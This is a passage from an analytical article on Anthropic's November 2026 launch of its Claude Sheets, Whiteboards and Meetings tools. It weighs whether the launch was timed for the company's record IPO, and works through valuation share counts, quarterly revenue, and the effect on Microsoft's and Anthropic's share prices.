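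But AI shares were already falling. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5% on November 5. Investors were worried about how the Democrats' midterm victories would affect AI companies and data centres. On the day of the launch, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported that the sell-off in AI stocks was continuing.

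The sell-off continued on November 17, when Salesforce shares fell 9.45% and those of ServiceNow, another maker of business software, fell 6.51%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). Shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had fallen 17% since the start of the previous week.

The timing of Microsoft's drop is decent evidence that the launch had some effect, since a general decline wouldn't normally hit one company within minutes of a competitor's announcement. But the launch may not explain all of the 2.2%. If similar companies fell by 1.5% that day (an invented figure), only about 0.7 percentage points would be specific to Microsoft. Anthropic also began marketing its shares that day, which may have drawn more attention to the launch than a new spreadsheet would usually get.

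On November 13, 东方财富网's *Anthropic新品引发微软股价下跌 但阿克曼仍看好其前景* (2026) reported that Bill Ackman, the founder of the investment firm Pershing Square, was still optimistic about Microsoft despite the fall in its share price. Neither Ackman's view nor the share price is much evidence of whether offices will use Claude Sheets, because hardly anyone had tried it by then.

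## The launch and Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic held the launch event on November 10, the first day of its roadshow, a series of presentations to potential investors before its initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public. In Fortune, Forlini described the office tools as an important part of Anthropic's effort to find more paying customers and raise revenue before the IPO. She also suggested that the idea of Claude changing other office jobs as it had changed programming could "energize the IPO" and push up the share price.

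Anthropic could badly need office customers without having planned the launch around investors, so its finances and the timing need separate answers.

### From the draft filing to the first day of trading

The formal listing process began five months before the launch, on June 1, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that six of Anthropic's backers had told the Financial Times they expected it to list in October at $2 trillion, which was sooner and at a higher value than it did. Anthropic published the first public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and left the price and the number of shares blank.

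| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft |
| October 26 | Public filing, with results for the first half of the year |
| November 2 | Amended filing adds third-quarter results |
| November 10 | Price range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares; the roadshow starts; Anthropic launches the office tools |
| November 17 | Another amended filing keeps the same range and number of shares |
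| November 18 | Anthropic sets the final price at $83 |
| November 19 | Trading starts at $111.50 and closes at $97.17 |

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, beating the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX set in June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, adds that Anthropic was raising another $26 billion at the same price through a private placement, a sale to selected buyers including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Nvidia.

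At $83 each, $81.3 billion comes to about 980 million shares. The day before pricing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares, plus an option for the underwriters (the banks selling the shares) to buy 123.75 million more. Together those make only about 949 million, so the offering must have grown after that filing.

### $1.3 trillion or $2 trillion?

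Anthropic's share price fell 13% between the opening and the close on its first day of trading, but reports of the company's value that day seem to disagree by about a third. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used the closing price. CBS News reported that the company had been worth more than $2 trillion earlier in the day.

Most of the gap comes from counting different shares. Singh reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic expected 13.09 billion shares to exist after the offering and the private placement. The larger final offering brings this to roughly 13.2 billion. A "fully diluted" count also includes options, restricted stock units (shares promised to employees) and other securities that could become shares later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values the company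 at $2.01 trillion at the opening price of $111.50, which implies about 18 billion shares.

| Shares counted | At $83 (offer price) | At $111.50 (opening) | At $97.17 (close) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 13.2 billion, existing shares only | $1.10 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $1.28 trillion |
| About 18 billion, fully diluted | $1.5 trillion | $2.01 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

So the $1.3 trillion headline matches the smaller count and the $2 trillion headline matches the larger. The same confusion arose on launch day, when headline valuations ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*).

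The fully diluted figure is probably the better guide to what investors think the whole business is worth, because most of the extra 4.8 billion shares are likely to be issued eventually. It slightly overstates the value, since people usually have to pay to turn an option into a share. The smaller figure is better for comparing Anthropic with Apple or Microsoft, whose published market values normally leave out unexercised options.

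### Why Anthropic wants customers who don't program

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the increase in dollars fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

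A company this size can't keep more than doubling its revenue every three months, and Anthropic warns investors in its filing not to expect it: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates" (quoted in IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026).

A shortage of office customers may not have caused the slowdown, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes it mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others, mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If that is right, a better model would help growth more than new office tools would.

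Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

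The net losses look far worse but are less informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that loss was an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising valuation, which increased the value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

The better reason to want new kinds of customer is how the current ones pay. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half, and that many customers have made no long-term commitment. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers are much firmer. As of early November, it had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Rijo says this covers the next two decades, which would average $45 billion a year, but some of it is due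 much sooner. One equipment lease costs about $125 billion over five years.

A company that uses Claude for programming can cut back next month if a competitor releases a better model, but one whose teams keep their budgets and meeting pages in Claude would find it harder to leave and may pay for seats by the year. For a business with Anthropic's obligations, this steady revenue could be worth more than an equal amount that customers could cut at short notice.

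On September 30, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. More than 1,900 of these had brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. If each of these large customers had spent only the minimum for its group, together they would have paid about $5.2 billion, or 15% of Anthropic's revenue of roughly $35 billion over that period. Their true share must be much higher, since few customers spend exactly the minimum, but it can't be calculated from these counts.

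Anthropic's existing customers were also spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. Their spending can't grow ninefold many more times, because they will run out of either programming work or money.

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average. At $75 a month each, Anthropic would need 7.5 million more of them to add 10% to its third-quarter revenue. Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats in January 2026, more than two years after it started selling Copilot to businesses, so this is possible but would take a lot of selling. Anthropic could also add the same revenue with fewer new users if each used Claude more, for example by handing it whole tasks as programmers do.

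Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that the company's filing cites more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year. Lorica rightly adds that this is not the same as revenue open to AI companies. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, or 0.17% of the $40 trillion, and much of that revenue comes from programmers, who are knowledge workers too. The larger figure mostly explains why investors would care about a shared spreadsheet, because the valuation makes more sense if Claude can do for other office workers some of what it did for programmers.

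### Did Anthropic time the launch for investors?

The launch date is the best evidence that the listing influenced the launch. A company whose draft filing was reviewed confidentially must normally publish the filing at least 15 days before its roadshow starts. Anthropic published on October 26, so the roadshow could begin on November 10 at the earliest. Anthropic therefore knew by late October at the latest when the roadshow might open, and had two weeks to set the date of a product event.

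The timing could still be a coincidence, because Anthropic released office features about ten times between January and early November, or roughly once a month. At that rate, some office launch was quite likely to fall between the public filing and the first day of trading, but the chance of one falling on a particular working day was only about 5%. Anthropic also presented Claude Meetings on November 10, two days before customers could use it, which would be a little odd if it had chosen the date because the product was ready.

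With 980 million shares on sale, each extra dollar on the offer price raised nearly $1 billion, almost all of it for Anthropic rather than for selling shareholders. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the price range, also reports that 20% of the shares were for individual investors, who are presumably more likely to notice that Claude can join video calls than to notice a table in a prospectus.

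Anthropic hasn't said that it planned the launch around the IPO, but its silence isn't evidence either way. US securities law allows ordinary product announcements while a company is selling shares but restricts how else it can promote itself, so Anthropic would have been unwise to say the two were linked even if it were true.

The case that Anthropic *built* the tools for the IPO is much weaker. File creation came out in September 2025, nine months before the confidential draft, and Cowork and the first interactive connectors followed in January 2026. Sheets and Whiteboards are an obvious next step after Docs and Slides. Forlini herself called the launch a "renewed push" for office workers, which implies that Anthropic had been trying for a while.

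The office tools are also a small part of what Anthropic told investors. Franzen writes that Anthropic, in a filing, describes Claude eventually working as millions of independent agents on assignments that last for weeks. Mowshowitz thinks the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. An investor's decision to buy the shares probably depends much more on whether they believe either of these plans than on Claude having a whiteboard or a spreadsheet with 144 functions.

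Anthropic would probably have released these tools in the autumn anyway, and it probably chose the day with investors in mind. Companies often do this, and the timing is weak evidence of how good the products are. The fixed date may have left less time to add features such as pivot tables.

### Did the launch raise the share price?

The launch's effect on Anthropic's value is harder to judge than its effect on Microsoft's, because Anthropic's shares weren't trading on November 10. Microsoft's shares fell that day, and their prices before and after the announcement can at least be compared. People were betting on Anthropic's value in prediction markets, which Mowshowitz reports had dropped by about 4% when news of the third-quarter revenue came out. But the price range for the listing appeared on the same day as the office tools, so a move in those markets on November 10 wouldn't show which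 of the two had caused it.

The range can't reflect how investors responded to the launch. According to Parekh, a different set of terms went out to banks late on Monday, November 9, and Anthropic withdrew it within hours. The terms it published on November 10 were for a somewhat smaller and cheaper offering. A week later, after investors had time to consider the new tools, the range was still $70 to $78. This is weak evidence against the launch having a large effect, since companies often wait until the last day to go above their range.

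Anthropic then priced the shares at $83, but that may not be a sign that the launch succeeded. Several of Forlini's sources thought Anthropic had set the range low on purpose so that it could beat expectations. Lior Prosor, managing partner of the venture fund Deep33, told Fortune that the discount was steeper than the market had anticipated and called it "a smart pricing strategy". The first day of trading fits this view. At the close, investors who had bought at $83 were ahead by almost $14 billion, which Anthropic and the selling shareholders could have had if they had sold at the closing price.

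Other influences on the price were at least as large as any new product:

- AI shares had been falling since early November. On the day Anthropic listed, major US stock indexes dropped to seven-month lows over worries about AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.
- The $26 billion from Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and others assured the remaining investors that large companies were buying at the same price.
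- Opinions on Anthropic's value differ enormously. The research firm New Constructs had said in October that it might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of the fully diluted value at the offer price.

Sheets and Whiteboards could have raised the share price by a dollar and no one could have detected it. On the first day, the shares moved by more than $14 between the opening and the close, with no news about office software to explain it.

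### What analysts and Anthropic have said since

Most comments since the listing have been about AI companies in general. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, called the listing "a critical step in reassuring the market about the potential for AI", but only the beginning. He was not commenting on spreadsheets or meetings. The Information's report on Microsoft's figures, which suggested that Claude was stalling inside Office apps, is more relevant to office customers.

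More detailed opinions should arrive in mid-December, because banks that sell a company's shares customarily wait 25 days after an IPO before their analysts publish research on the company. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, so many of the analysts who will follow it most closely have had to wait. Their first reports will probably be favourable, as they usually are when the analyst's bank has just helped sell the shares.

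Anthropic has not reported revenue from the new tools. Its filings cover results only up to September 30, six weeks before Sheets and Whiteboards launched. Since the launch, its posts on Claude Meetings and on connectors for developers have discussed features rather than sales.

The fourth-quarter results, probably due early in 2027, will be the first to include the tools, but may not reveal much about them. Anthropic doesn't sell Sheets or Whiteboards separately, and much of Meetings is free for now, so any revenue will show up as extra seats or usage. Two figures from the IPO filing would be more useful than total revenue, if Anthropic updates them: the number of Enterprise users who don't write code, and the monthly revenue from each of them, which was below $75.
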